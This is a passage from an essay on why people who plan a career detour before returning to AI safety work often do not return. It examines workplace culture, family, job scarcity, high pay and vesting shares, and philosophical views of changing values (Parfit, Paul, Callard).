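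Honest reports should average about 50% winning tosses. The bankers who had answered everyday questions reported 51.6%, and those who had answered questions about work reported 58.2%. The second figure is too high to be plausibly due to luck, although nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied. Questions about work had no such effect on employees in other industries, so the experimenters attributed the difference to banking culture.

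The result may not apply to banks in general. In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the task with bankers in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific and found no significant increase in dishonesty. The original finding might have been a fluke, or that bank's culture might have been unusually bad.

Even if the first result is right, it is only indirectly relevant to a plan to return. The experiment measured honesty over a few minutes, and a person can be honest while giving up on AI safety. The result also suggests the bankers hadn't lost their ordinary standards, since those thinking about home reported almost honestly. On this view, a job affects which of a person's values seem relevant at the time, and a consultant's concern about AI might come back once she spends time with people who share it. The experiment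 can't show whether that would still be true after ten years at the firm.

If people come to care about what they spend their time on, a demanding job elsewhere should gradually make them care about that job instead of EA. Jurczyk's interviews offer weak support for this. Ten people mentioned activities such as attending groups and reading EA material, and most seemed to think that these helped prevent drift. One said that organising activities, rather than just attending them, makes a person more concerned with EA. But Jurczyk suspected that some interviewees were repeating advice from posts they had read on the subject.

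### Partners, children and relocation

Life changes such as starting work, moving city, marrying and having children were a large factor for many of the people Savoie had tracked. One reader replied that these events explain very little on their own. People who say they are ending a relationship because they are moving away often mean that they don't like the other person enough to try long distance. Similarly, "she moved city" might mean that she lost the friends who kept her motivated, or that she had been looking for a reason to stop.

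Some evidence from outside EA suggests that such events matter. West quotes a study of religion in which marriage, divorce and relocation significantly increased the chance that people changed or abandoned the faith they grew up in. The study describes these events as social disruptions, which would fit the loss of contact described above. However, marriage can also bring someone into a new community, and people who relocate can usually find a new church more easily than a new AI safety office.

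A family can affect a planned return in at least three ways, only one of which involves a change in values. Small children take up evenings that a parent might have spent on a research project or a job application. A partner's job may tie the family to one city, a serious obstacle because so many AI safety employers are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Some people also decide that their family now comes first. Twelve of Jurczyk's interviewees named conflicting values as a reason that they or others might leave or withdraw, and family was one of the main examples. But most people's altruism has limits, and a limit set by family can still leave room for a great deal of it. One interviewee was happy to give more than 10% of their income, as long as their children didn't have to go without.

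Savoie didn't count it as drift when a couple who had always planned to have children had them and rearranged their lives in the usual ways. This seems fair, because their earlier plans already included those changes. But a career plan can fail to account for children. If a 23-year-old expects to leave consulting at 30 for a junior research job abroad, and also expects to have two children by then, her plans may conflict. She could then stay in consulting without her values having changed.

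The community can also make returning harder by expecting it to fail. Denise Melchin's acquaintances assumed that she had lost interest after having a baby. She said that nobody asked her children's father, also an EA member, whether he wanted to stay at home.

The self-fulfilling assumption Melchin warned about can also grow stronger over time. If an organiser assumes a new mother has lost interest and doesn't tell her about a research job, she never applies. A year later, the organiser sees that she has done nothing in the field and becomes surer that she has lost interest. The same could happen to a consultant whose friends privately assume she won't return. Melchin gave only one person's account and did not know of particular jobs she had missed, so nobody can say how common this is. Friends could easily prevent it by asking people whether they still want to hear about jobs.

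Savoie agreed that EA members read too much into some life changes, including a new child. He said the parents he spoke to were unusually reflective about how children had affected them, perhaps because EA members discuss parenthood more than choosing a partner or moving city. Another commenter listed parents who had remained very involved, including Toby Ord of Giving What We Can. These examples show that parents can stay highly committed, but a list of well-known people leaves out parents who found they couldn't.

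### When there is no job to return to

Some people want to return and have the time, but can't because nobody hires them. Stronger motivation or more meetups would do little to help them.

Rethink Charity (2019), which then ran the EA Survey, asked what stopped people from becoming more involved. Of 1,756 respondents, who could choose several answers, 514 (29%) said too few job opportunities suited them, and 410 (23%) said it was too hard to get an EA job, with some overlap between the two groups. Less engaged members more often said they had no EA friends or no local group, while highly engaged members more often said EA jobs were too hard to get. Friends may therefore matter most for keeping someone interested, and hiring for whether they then become more involved.

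The question didn't define "EA job", which could mean a job at an EA organisation or any job that EA members think has a high impact. About half of those who found such jobs too hard to get didn't plan to work at an EA nonprofit, so they may have been thinking of a wider range of employers.

The survey also gives a rough idea of the competition for jobs at EA organisations. Of the 887 respondents who had applied to or planned to work at one, 280 (32%) had worked at one at some point and 607 had not. Only 207 respondents held such a job at the time. If a fifth of those jobs became vacant in a year, there would be about 41 openings for 607 people, or about one for every 15. This estimate leaves out jobs at new organisations, which would improve the odds, and applicants from outside the survey, who would worsen them.

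A person can be fully committed and still fail under such conditions. If each application has a probability *p* of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one offer after *n* applications is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each application has a 2% chance of success, 20 applications give a 33% chance of at least one offer, and 50 give 64%. But the outcomes aren't independent, because an applicant who lacks something one employer wants probably lacks it for the next employer too. The chance of success after many rejections is therefore lower than this calculation implies. Someone with a demanding job may manage only a handful of applications a year, and might reasonably stop after two or three years of rejection.

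Many people are never rejected because they never apply. In Rethink Charity's analysis, people with high incomes were less likely to have applied to an EA organisation, and a 40-year-old was about 15% less likely to have applied than a 20-year-old. The odds of having applied were about 2.9 times as high for people who had attended EA Global, CEA's main conference, as for those who hadn't. This roughly fits the idea that people settle into well-paid careers and lose touch. But some high earners had chosen to donate instead, and people who already wanted an EA job had a good reason to go to the conference.

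Experience gained elsewhere may help if it is the right kind. Among respondents who listed their experience, 31% of those who had worked at an EA organisation had at least three years in management, compared with 21% of those who still hoped to work at one. Some of the first group presumably gained that experience at the EA organisation, so the gap doesn't show that employers preferred experienced managers. In a separate survey, EA leaders had named government and policy experience, along with management, as the community's greatest needs, while software engineering was the most common background among EA Survey respondents.

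These figures are seven years old, cover every cause and mostly concern a small group of charities. AI safety has grown a great deal since then. The notes to 80,000 Hours' podcast *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), recorded in April 2026, advertise openings at LawZero and a range of grantmaking jobs at the funder Coefficient Giving. LawZero is a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal to build safer AI systems. In October, Bengio wrote that the governments of Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work, but that it and similar groups lacked time and people.

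Job advertisements show that employers are hiring, but not whom they hire. There seem to be no published figures on how often experienced applicants from consulting, finance or ordinary software jobs get AI safety jobs, or on whether employers regard time away as useful experience or as a lack of commitment. Bengio was addressing researchers at the leading AI companies, whose skills are almost exactly what LawZero needs, so his appeal is no evidence that a returning management consultant would be hired. Employers could help by publishing how many people from each background apply and how many are hired.

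### Is a job at a frontier AI company a return?

Frontier AI companies are hard to classify because they build the most capable models and also employ many of the people who work on AI safety. A person who moves from a bank to a safety team at Anthropic would normally count as having returned. Someone who joins to make models more capable, and plans to switch to safety later, is on a detour much closer to the field. People in AI safety disagree about whether either job reduces the danger from AI.

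In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety-minded staff should leave. He thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. Chief executives answer to shareholders, and each believes their company must reach self-improving AI before its rivals or China do. Bengio rejects this reasoning because he thinks no company or country is prepared to build such systems safely, so it matters less who gets there first. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time.

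Bengio also says he discounted colleagues' warnings for years. He told himself that the dangers were remote and that others would find solutions, because he needed to believe this to keep doing work he loved. ChatGPT's release made that impossible for him. His account supports the idea that a job can influence a person's beliefs about its risks. He is recruiting for his own organisation, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

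Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that company staff have information and resources the public doesn't. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes another argument common among his former colleagues, that less conscientious people will replace them if they leave. The same reasoning applies to whole companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that staff carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

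The argument about replacement is much stronger for some jobs than for others. If a careless safety researcher replaces a careful one, the company's models may become more dangerous. But if a researcher who makes models more capable would be replaced by someone equally good, staying achieves almost nothing, and the researcher could spend those years on something more useful. The argument also assumes that the careful person can change what the company does. Some safety-minded people evidently think they can. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

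Events in 2026 provide some evidence that concern can survive inside these companies. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. He gave up his equity to leave, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

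Marks's observation is some evidence that working at an AI company doesn't generally wear away people's concern, since senior staff have usually been there longest. But many of them were worried before they joined. Hubinger had been working on these problems for almost a decade, according to Benton, whom he used to manage. AI companies are also unlike most places where people build career capital. Colleagues at Anthropic discuss AI risk constantly, while a consultant may go months without hearing it mentioned. And people whose concern has faded have no reason to resign or post about it, so public statements can't show what share of staff still care.

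Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked in a race. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), relays more of his story from *New York* magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When he started, the job felt much like any other mathematical research, and it seemed he could leave the philosophical and strategic questions to others. He became frightened only when he saw what the company expected its next models to do.

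According to the blog, the eight had known about the dangers when they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Employees described managers who listened carefully and promised changes but didn't make them. The reasons for leaving weren't all about catastrophic risk, and included military contracts and a belief that research on unemployment would be better done elsewhere.

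People can stay concerned about AI safety without acting on that concern. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, despite seeing a decent chance of the race spiralling out of control. Such people haven't drifted in Savoie's sense, because they still want to help. But if Bengio is right, their work may do little to reduce the danger, and a survey asking whether they care about AI safety would not detect the problem.

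Leaving a company doesn't always lead to direct work either. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. Benton left Anthropic's safety team at about the same time and was just as worried, but he arranged to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He thought governments were unlikely to restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies could see inside them, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

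## Does a high salary make it harder to leave?

Coxon gave up shares to leave Anthropic, and most people who move from a well-paid job to a charity or a government post will give up money too. People call high pay "golden handcuffs" when it keeps someone in a job they would otherwise leave. The phrase covers at least four different problems.

Someone may have fixed commitments, such as a mortgage or school fees, that a lower salary would not cover. Their idea of an adequate income may have risen with their pay. They may be able to afford the lower salary but dislike it because they compare it with what they earn now (salary anchoring). Or their employer may have promised them shares they will lose if they leave before a certain date.

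There is good evidence that debt leads some graduates to avoid low-paid public-interest jobs, and fairly good evidence that the income people consider adequate rises with what they earn. But there is almost no direct evidence linking pay to non-return among people concerned about AI.

### Moving from $300,000 to $120,000

Suppose a software engineer plans to leave a $300,000 job after three years for a $120,000 job at an AI safety nonprofit. She is the only earner in a married couple and lives in a US state with no income tax, so her take-home pay would fall from about $230,000 to about $100,000. The table shows what happens if her household spends $90,000 or $220,000 a year, ignoring interest and investment returns.

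| | Spends $90,000 | Spends $220,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved in each year of the old job | $140,000 | $10,000 |
| Savings after three years | $420,000 | $30,000 |
| How long those savings last with no income | 4 years 8 months | 7 weeks |
| Yearly balance in the nonprofit job | $10,000 left over | $120,000 short |

If she spends $90,000 a year, she can take the nonprofit job without changing how she lives. If she has the same values but spends $220,000, her savings will cover the shortfall for three months, and then she has to cut her spending by more than half.

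How hard that cut would be depends on what the $220,000 pays for. If $50,000 goes on housing and other fixed commitments, she can get down to $100,000 by spending much less on everything else. If the fixed commitments come to $120,000, she can't afford the nonprofit job even if she cuts all her other spending. To take it, she would have to sell the house or move her children to another school, and her partner and children would have a say in that.

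The salaries in this example are illustrative, and the real gap depends heavily on the new employer. 80,000 Hours lists high pay among the attractions of frontier AI companies but gives no figures. Someone who leaves a bank for a safety team at one of these companies may take a small pay cut or none, so money is probably a bigger obstacle to joining a nonprofit, a university or a government. Comparing salaries can also understate the gap, because technology companies often pay partly in shares. 80,000 Hours gives the extreme example of Dropbox, where the hundredth employee made $10 million.

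### When the shares vest

Suppose the engineer also has $200,000 of shares that will vest, or become hers to keep, in a year, worth about $140,000 after tax. Waiting for them would leave her with $700,000 in savings if she spends $90,000 a year, or $180,000 if she spends $220,000.

The extra year makes little difference to whether the low spender can leave, since she could already afford to. It gives her more money to save or donate, but she does one year less of direct work. For the high spender, $180,000 would cover the shortfall in the nonprofit job for 18 months. That helps if she uses the time to cut her spending, but otherwise it only delays when she runs out of money.

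A single grant of shares therefore gives her a reason to delay leaving only until it vests. But many employers keep granting more. Suppose a company gives her $200,000 of shares every year, and each grant vests in four equal yearly parts. After four years, $200,000 of shares vests every year, but whenever she leaves, she forfeits at least $300,000 of shares that haven't vested.

This loss is easy to exaggerate. Unvested shares are mostly pay for work she hasn't done yet, so in one sense giving them up is like giving up next year's salary. The main difference is timing. If $200,000 vests on 1 March, she loses that amount by resigning in February instead of April. She can reasonably choose the month with this in mind, but if she always waits for the next vesting date, she will never leave.

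### Do people come to need more as they earn more?

The economist Bernard van Praag has studied how people's standards change with their income since around 1970. In his surveys, people write down what household income they would call very low, low, insufficient, sufficient, good and very good in their own circumstances. Averaging the logarithms of a person's answers gives a measure of their standards, μ, which he relates to their current household income *y* and family size *n*:

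μ = *α* ln *y* + *β* ln *n* + *γ*

If *α* were 0, people's standards would not depend on their income, while if it were 1, they would rise in full proportion to it and a raise would bring no lasting increase in satisfaction. *The Connexion between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction* (Van Praag, 2004) puts *α* at about 0.5 to 0.6 and calls the effect "preference drift".

Suppose the engineer thought $90,000 was sufficient when she took home $100,000. By this estimate, multiplying her take-home pay by 2.3 should raise her standard by a factor of between 2.3<sup>0.5</sup> and 2.3<sup>0.6</sup>, or roughly 1.5 to 1.65. She would then consider about $137,000 to $148,000 sufficient. The nonprofit job would have met her standard before she took the $300,000 job, but now it falls well short, even if she cares about AI safety as much as ever.

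*The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness* (Stutzer, 2003) found similar results in interviews with about 4,500 residents of Switzerland. On average, people with a 10% higher household income named a "sufficient" income that was 4.2% higher. In communities where the average income was 10% higher, the amount people named was 2.3% higher if they had contact with their neighbours and 1.2% higher if they didn't. Higher living costs could explain part of both increases, but they should affect both groups, so they probably don't explain the difference. Couples with two young children named an amount about 19% higher than single people on the same income, so someone who starts a family during a detour may need more money whatever job they are in.

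These estimates mostly compare different people at a single point in time. Someone who has always wanted an expensive life may look for a high-paying job, in which case the job did not create the desire. Stutzer also found that people's standards in one year were related to their income the year before, but that could have the same explanation.

The Swiss respondents also had more income, on average, than they considered sufficient. Their average household income was 5,653 francs a month, and the average amount they considered sufficient was 4,422 francs, about 22% less. Many of them could presumably have taken a modest pay cut and still had what they considered enough, whereas the engineer's take-home pay would fall by 57%.

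Stutzer found signs that the standards by which people judge their income rise faster and further than they fall. People who had been better off in the past seemed to have adapted less to their new situation than people who had been worse off. In Van Praag's account, people judge a future raise by their present standards and are then somewhat disappointed when those standards rise. By the same reasoning, someone who earns $300,000 and expects a pay cut to be painful should be pleasantly surprised when her standards fall. If standards fall more slowly and less far than they rise, she may get less of that relief.

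Economists disagree about whether people adapt to income. *Happiness Adaptation to Income beyond "Basic Needs"*, which uses German data and surveys of more than 600,000 Europeans, finds that people in the richer half of European countries get used to higher incomes, but that this may take more than five years. *People do not adapt* (Kaiser, 2020) analyses life satisfaction over time and finds no such adaptation. If Kaiser is right, a high salary might be just as hard to give up as if people did adapt, because they would stay more satisfied for as long as they had it.

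### Comparing a job with the last one

Salary anchoring could affect even the engineer who spends only $90,000 a year. She would lose $130,000 a year that she wasn't spending, but she may still see the pay cut as a setback.

Suppose a loss feels twice as bad as an equal gain feels good. A student choosing between a nonprofit job and one that pays $130,000 more would see the difference as a gain she would forgo by joining the nonprofit. After three years in the better-paid job, she would see it as a loss, which would weigh as much as forgoing a gain of $260,000. Those three years would have made the nonprofit harder to choose, even though her values, her spending and the two offers had not changed.

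Nobody seems to have tested this on people deciding whether to return to direct work, and the factor of two is only an assumption. Stutzer's finding that people adjust slowly to being worse off is consistent with it, but he asked what income people considered sufficient, and someone can consider $100,000 sufficient and still hate taking a pay cut.

It would help to know which of these is the main problem, because they call for different responses. Someone whose standards have risen may need to live on less for a while to see whether she minds. Someone anchored to her salary could already be living on less, and might do better to compare the nonprofit's offer with what other nonprofit employees earn.

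### What happens when students have less debt

The best causal evidence on money and career choice concerns student debt, a kind of fixed commitment. Graduates with more debt differ from other graduates in many ways, including their families' wealth, so comparing the two groups can be misleading. This may be partly why most research on law students found no clear link between debt and drifting away from public-interest work.

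*Educational debt burden and career choice* (Field, 2009) avoided this problem with a lottery at New York University's law school, which assigned admitted students to one of two aid packages worth the same amount. One gave them a loan, which the school would pay off if they worked in public-interest law. The other covered their tuition from the start, but they had to reimburse the school if they didn't do such work.

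Under both packages, the school ultimately paid the tuition of graduates who went into public-interest law, while those who joined a corporate firm paid their own. The main difference was that one group spent law school in debt. Yet the students whose tuition was covered had a public-interest placement rate 36 to 45% higher, in relative terms, than the students with loans. For example, if 30% of the loan group had taken public-interest jobs, the rate in the tuition group would have been 41 to 44%.

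Some students learned the lottery result before deciding whether to enrol, and among them, those offered the tuition package were twice as likely to enrol. The two groups that enrolled may therefore have differed in ways that affected their careers. The comparison is more reliable for students who learned the result after deciding.

The experiment shows that people can react to how a financial obligation is arranged as well as to its size. This makes it more plausible that an engineer would be reluctant to "lose" unvested shares even if she would happily turn down a new job offering the same amount. But the lottery did not change anyone's salary. The graduates were also choosing where to start, so the experiment can't show whether a lawyer who has spent five years at a firm would accept a pay cut.

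In *Constrained After College*, Rothstein and Rouse (2007) studied a larger change in student debt. An unnamed, highly selective American university replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants, first for low-income students in 1998 and then for everyone on aid in 2001. Average loans among students who needed aid fell from about $15,500 to under $3,500. Rothstein and Rouse compared students with similar finances before and after the change, and used students without aid to account for changes in the job market.

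An extra $10,000 of debt made graduates an estimated 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to take a job in a nonprofit, government or education. About 17% normally took such jobs. The extra debt also raised the average starting salary by about $2,000, although this estimate was less certain. Paying off $10,000 over ten years would have cost about $1,380 a year, and an extra $2,000 in salary would have been worth about $1,340 after a tax rate of a third. The graduates therefore seem to have chosen jobs that paid about enough extra to cover their loan payments.

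Education accounted for more than half of the effect on job choice. Debt had little measurable effect on the share of graduates going into consulting, banking and finance, which together employed over half of those who had a job by graduation. This is some evidence that debt is not the main reason graduates of elite universities choose these careers.

The university in the study also asked final-year students to pledge donations for each of the next five years. In the first year, about a quarter of graduates gave less than they had pledged, and more debt seemed to make this more likely. Rothstein and Rouse suggest that students had not anticipated how tight money would be after graduation, though they describe the evidence as tentative. A student planning to do direct work later could make the same mistake without losing any motivation.

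Ryan surveyed law students for *Paying for Law School* and also concluded that loan debt affects their career choices, though a survey of intentions is weaker evidence than a lottery. Ryan recommends the US government's Public Service Loan Forgiveness programme, which cancels the remaining student loans of people who work long enough in government or at a nonprofit.

These studies do not show that high pay keeps people from leaving. They could even support a detour through a well-paid job, since someone who clears their loans in three years there has removed one obstacle to public-interest work. But the plan can still fail if new commitments replace the loans, as happened to Hunter McCoy, the lawyer Van Teutem writes about.

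### Evidence about people concerned with AI

The evidence on this group is indirect. High earners in the 2019 EA Survey were less likely to have applied to EA organisations, but some had already decided to donate instead.

Coxon's resignation shows that high pay doesn't stop everyone from leaving. Most corporate lawyers also eventually leave the largest firms, but seldom for public-interest work. Pay may therefore influence where people go next more than whether they leave.

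None of these sources recorded what people were spending, how much they had saved or when their shares would vest. Vesting dates would be particularly useful because, if unvested shares keep people in their jobs, resignations should rise just after large blocks vest. A researcher could then check how many of the people who resigned moved into AI safety. A company going public could provide another test, because many employees can then sell their shares at about the same time. If money had been holding them back, more of them should move to lower-paid direct work in the following year or two. If they mostly stayed, or left for other well-paid jobs, pay was probably not the main obstacle.

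### Savings as a way back

A high salary can also pay for a return. How much it helps depends on how much of it a person keeps. Someone who takes home *y* and spends *c* each year for *t* years can then live without any income for

*t* × (*y* − *c*) ÷ *c* years

Spending less leaves more to save and makes the savings last longer. With take-home pay of $230,000 a year, someone who spends $90,000 saves enough in one year to live for about 19 months without income. Someone who spends $150,000 saves enough for about six months, and someone who spends $220,000 saves enough for less than three weeks.

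Savings are especially valuable in a field where jobs are scarce. They could pay for six months of unpaid research, a short fellowship or a long series of applications. Someone with no savings has to find the new job while still doing the old one, and may have to accept the first offer that covers the bills.

80,000 Hours' *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths, policy, startups* compares consulting with nonprofit work and finds that consulting is clearly better for only one kind of career capital, financial runway. But it adds that people often save less than they had hoped in their first couple of years, because their colleagues earn and spend a lot. This fits Stutzer's finding about neighbours.

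Some of the people 80,000 Hours advised did return from corporate jobs to direct work. The same article quotes Lewis Bollard, who left the consulting firm Bain after a year, before he had much time to get used to the money, and later became a program officer at Open Philanthropy. He called consulting "a sort of a cop out" because he hadn't been ready to work on animal advocacy full time, and he didn't think he had learned many useful skills.

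The article advises consultants to consider staying longer if they need more savings. This is sensible for someone with a fixed target, such as a year of living costs. Without one, the advice gives people a reason to stay indefinitely, because the amount they need rises with their spending.

Low spending can make a return affordable even for people who save nothing. Habiba Islam, who kept only £25,000 a year, had no expensive lifestyle to give up when she left consulting. Similarly, if the engineer who spends $90,000 donated the other $140,000 every year, she could still live on the nonprofit's salary, but without savings she would need the job offer before she resigned.

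## Is not returning always a mistake?

Money, lost contacts and scarce jobs can stop people who still want to return. Other people stop wanting to return, and some of them may have good reasons. Joey Savoie compared losing altruistic motivation to gaining weight in middle age, which no teenager expects, and advised people to arrange their lives so that the better choice is the easier one. The comparison fits only if people who drift are failing by their own standards, and several readers doubted that this was true of most people who become less involved.

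### People who regret nothing

The critic who imagined a parent giving less after starting a family contrasted this with failing to quit smoking, which people usually regret. The critic argued that if neither the parent nor their younger self would regret the change, the younger self shouldn't try to prevent it. The critic also worried that if EA members could explain reduced commitment only as moral failure, they would become suspicious of anyone who had children or did well in an ordinary profession.

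Another reader argued more generally that if someone thinks a plan is a good idea and three years later thinks it isn't, it seems sensible, without further details, to trust the later opinion. People find this hard to apply to themselves because they can't currently think of a good reason to change their minds (if they could, they would already have done so). The reader thought binding one's future self was uncooperative and needed a strong justification, but accepted that people often fail at worthwhile goals because they didn't commit to them.

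Someone who planned to work on AI safety could abandon that plan while still acting on the values that led her to make it. She might find good evidence that the danger is smaller than she thought. She might discover that many applicants are at least as good as she is, so an employer would lose little by hiring one of them instead. Or her outside job might turn out to do more good than she expected.

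But extra experience is a reason to trust someone's later opinion only if it is relevant to the question, and experience from a career detour may not be. A consultant who has spent three years on supply chains knows more about business and probably more about herself, but she may know less about AI than she did as a student, when she read about it every week.

### Being glad afterwards

Another commenter replied to the critic with a third case, which they thought was common, where the younger self would regret the outcome but the older self doesn't. The older self may talk about having become wiser.

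Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes a case like this in *Big Decisions* (2006). A man hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as all his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child and became boring as they had, but he was happy. She asks who can judge whether he chose correctly.

The man's happiness can't settle the question. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines arguments that go from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". Such reasoning seems to work for someone deciding whether to finish a paper or go to the cinema. But a fourteen-year-old considering having a baby can also correctly predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it. If she waits, she will probably be glad about that too. By the same reasoning, she should both have the baby now and wait, so the reasoning must be wrong in at least one case.

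Harman also considers a principle that might justify such reasoning. Roughly, if people expect to have a reasonable preference later, and to be in no worse a position to judge then, they should already share it now. When someone spends ten years at a bank, people usually disagree about whether she meets the second condition. Her being content doesn't show that her judgement is intact.

A simple calculation shows how little contentment may reveal. Suppose half of the people who give up on returning have learned something important, and the other half have only adapted to their surroundings. If 95% of the first group and 80% of the second are content, the chance that a contented person has learned something is

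0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%

This is barely higher than the original 50%. Regret is more informative, since only 20% of the people who regret the change would have learned something. The numbers are invented, but contentment will be weak evidence whenever most people come to like the life they have.

The commenter who described the third case concluded that there was no safe default. Guarding against a change in values can look fanatical, but someone who does nothing to prevent it isn't taking their present values seriously and has in effect decided to accept whatever values they end up with. Planning to trust their later reflection doesn't solve this, because their idea of good reflection may drift too.

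This argument shows that doing nothing is also a choice, but it doesn't justify every precaution. Talking to a friend once a year about whether the plan still makes sense rules out very little, but making it nearly impossible to change careers would prevent even changes the person had good reason to make.

### The Russian who expected to lose his ideals

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to, and tells her to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her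 to revoke the document.

Normally, a person can release someone from a promise made to them. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares this to a general who tells his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, then orders a retreat, which the troops should obey. A smoker who makes a friend promise to withhold cigarettes and later begs for one may be an exception, because addiction clouds judgement, but the Russian's mind is clear. His wife can still consider herself bound if she thinks that, in some sense, she made the promise to someone else.

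Parfit thinks this belief makes sense. On his view, what matters in survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. When they have weakened enough, we can naturally speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife can then say that she made her promise to the young man, and that he is no longer there to release her from it.

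This gives some support to people who ask a friend to hold them to a plan to return, but it also suggests that the plan may become less binding. Parfit finds it plausible that people are less bound by past commitments when they are less connected to the self who made them. A 35-year-old banker could argue that a 22-year-old she barely resembles had no right to choose her career. Parfit admits that people can talk about new selves insincerely, and a banker who wants to keep her salary has an obvious motive to do so.

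Parfit also discusses how much weight people should give to values they expect to acquire. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If these were only preferences, he could keep both ways of life open. But Parfit argues that if the man thinks his present values are better justified, it would be irrational to give the future ones equal weight. Expecting to become wiser makes no difference, because if he already knows what his wiser self will think and trusts that judgement, he has in effect changed his mind.

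Parfit sees no general reason to assume that people become wiser rather than less wise. He points out that people often lose their ideals, and that many poets choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected work.

Parfit takes seriously the objection that it is arrogant to assume one's present values are the right ones. But he notes that this doubt is a reason to give weight to everyone who is equally likely to be right, and one's future self has no special claim. A student who suspects that her concern about AI is only youthful enthusiasm therefore doesn't need to defer to the banker she might become. She can talk now to well-informed people who disagree with her.

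People sometimes lose a desire without changing their minds about what is valuable. Parfit wanted to be a poet from age 7 to 24, then lost the desire without deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. He thought most people would find it hard to believe that his old desire gave him a reason to write poems now. Someone could lose interest in AI safety in a similar way. But Parfit's desire was mainly about his own life, whereas someone who still believes that AI puts other people in danger has a reason to help even if she no longer wants to.

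### Choosing a job that may change you

L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes their core beliefs, values or way of life. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2021) applies this idea to an EA member choosing between graduate school, law school and a job in finance that would let them donate more. If they go into finance, they might stay committed, or they might come to think they need to spend more on themselves to do good. They can't be sure in advance whether such a change would be a response to good arguments or a rationalisation of habits picked up at work.

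People considering a job in finance could look at what happened to others who worked there, but those people may differ from them in ways they can't identify. They could also look at how previous career moves affected them, but finance may be different. A summer internship would be more direct evidence, although one realistic enough to be informative may already start to change them.

Sebo and Paul describe two ways to treat the values a person might come to hold. On the "ex ante privilege" view, people act on their present preferences and use predictions about their future preferences only as information. On the "equal weight" view, present and future preferences count equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Richard Pettigrew allows the weights to vary.

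Suppose a student rates returning to AI safety 10 and staying in finance 2, while the banker she expects to become would rate them 4 and 9. If *w* is the weight on her present self, returning is better when

10*w* + 4(1 − *w*) > 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*)

This is true if *w* is above 5/13, or about 38%. With equal weights she should plan to return, but if the banker gets two-thirds of the weight, she should plan to stay. She still has to choose the weights and assume that a rating of 10 means the same to both selves. Paul also objects that this approach treats a person's future self like a stranger.

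The calculation also leaves out the other selves she could become. If she went straight into AI safety, she would probably develop a researcher's preferences instead of a banker's. Sebo and Paul ask whether people should consider only the self a given choice would produce or all the selves they might become, and find no simple answer. They suspect that people committed to impartiality will lean towards considering many perspectives, including those of other people.

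Many philosophers reject Paul's claim that people can't know what a transformative experience will be like. Their objections seem especially strong for careers. A student can ask bankers about their work, and the value of AI safety research depends mainly on how it affects other people, not on how it feels to do it. But she can't find out how likely she is to change her mind about returning, because nobody has measured how often people like her do.

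Ullmann-Margalit advises approaching large decisions through smaller, reversible steps, as when a couple moves in together before marrying. A graduate could similarly agree to one year in consulting instead of five. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that love can change someone completely through a series of steps, none of which is transformative on its own. Savoie's Alice never took a large step either. Small steps are safer only if the graduate stops now and then to check where they are leading.

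### Values that take practice

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people can work towards new values, and that this takes longer than a single decision. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) begins with a dilemma. If someone's new values are continuous with their old ones, they don't seem to have changed much. If they aren't, it is hard to see how the person could have caused the change themselves.

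She calls her solution aspiration. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what an expert tastes, but a vague sense that there is something worth appreciating can give them a provisional reason to keep trying. Callard calls this a "proleptic" reason. According to *The Philosophers' Magazine*'s review of her book *Aspiration*, she rejects the idea that people simply decide to change and the change then happens by itself.

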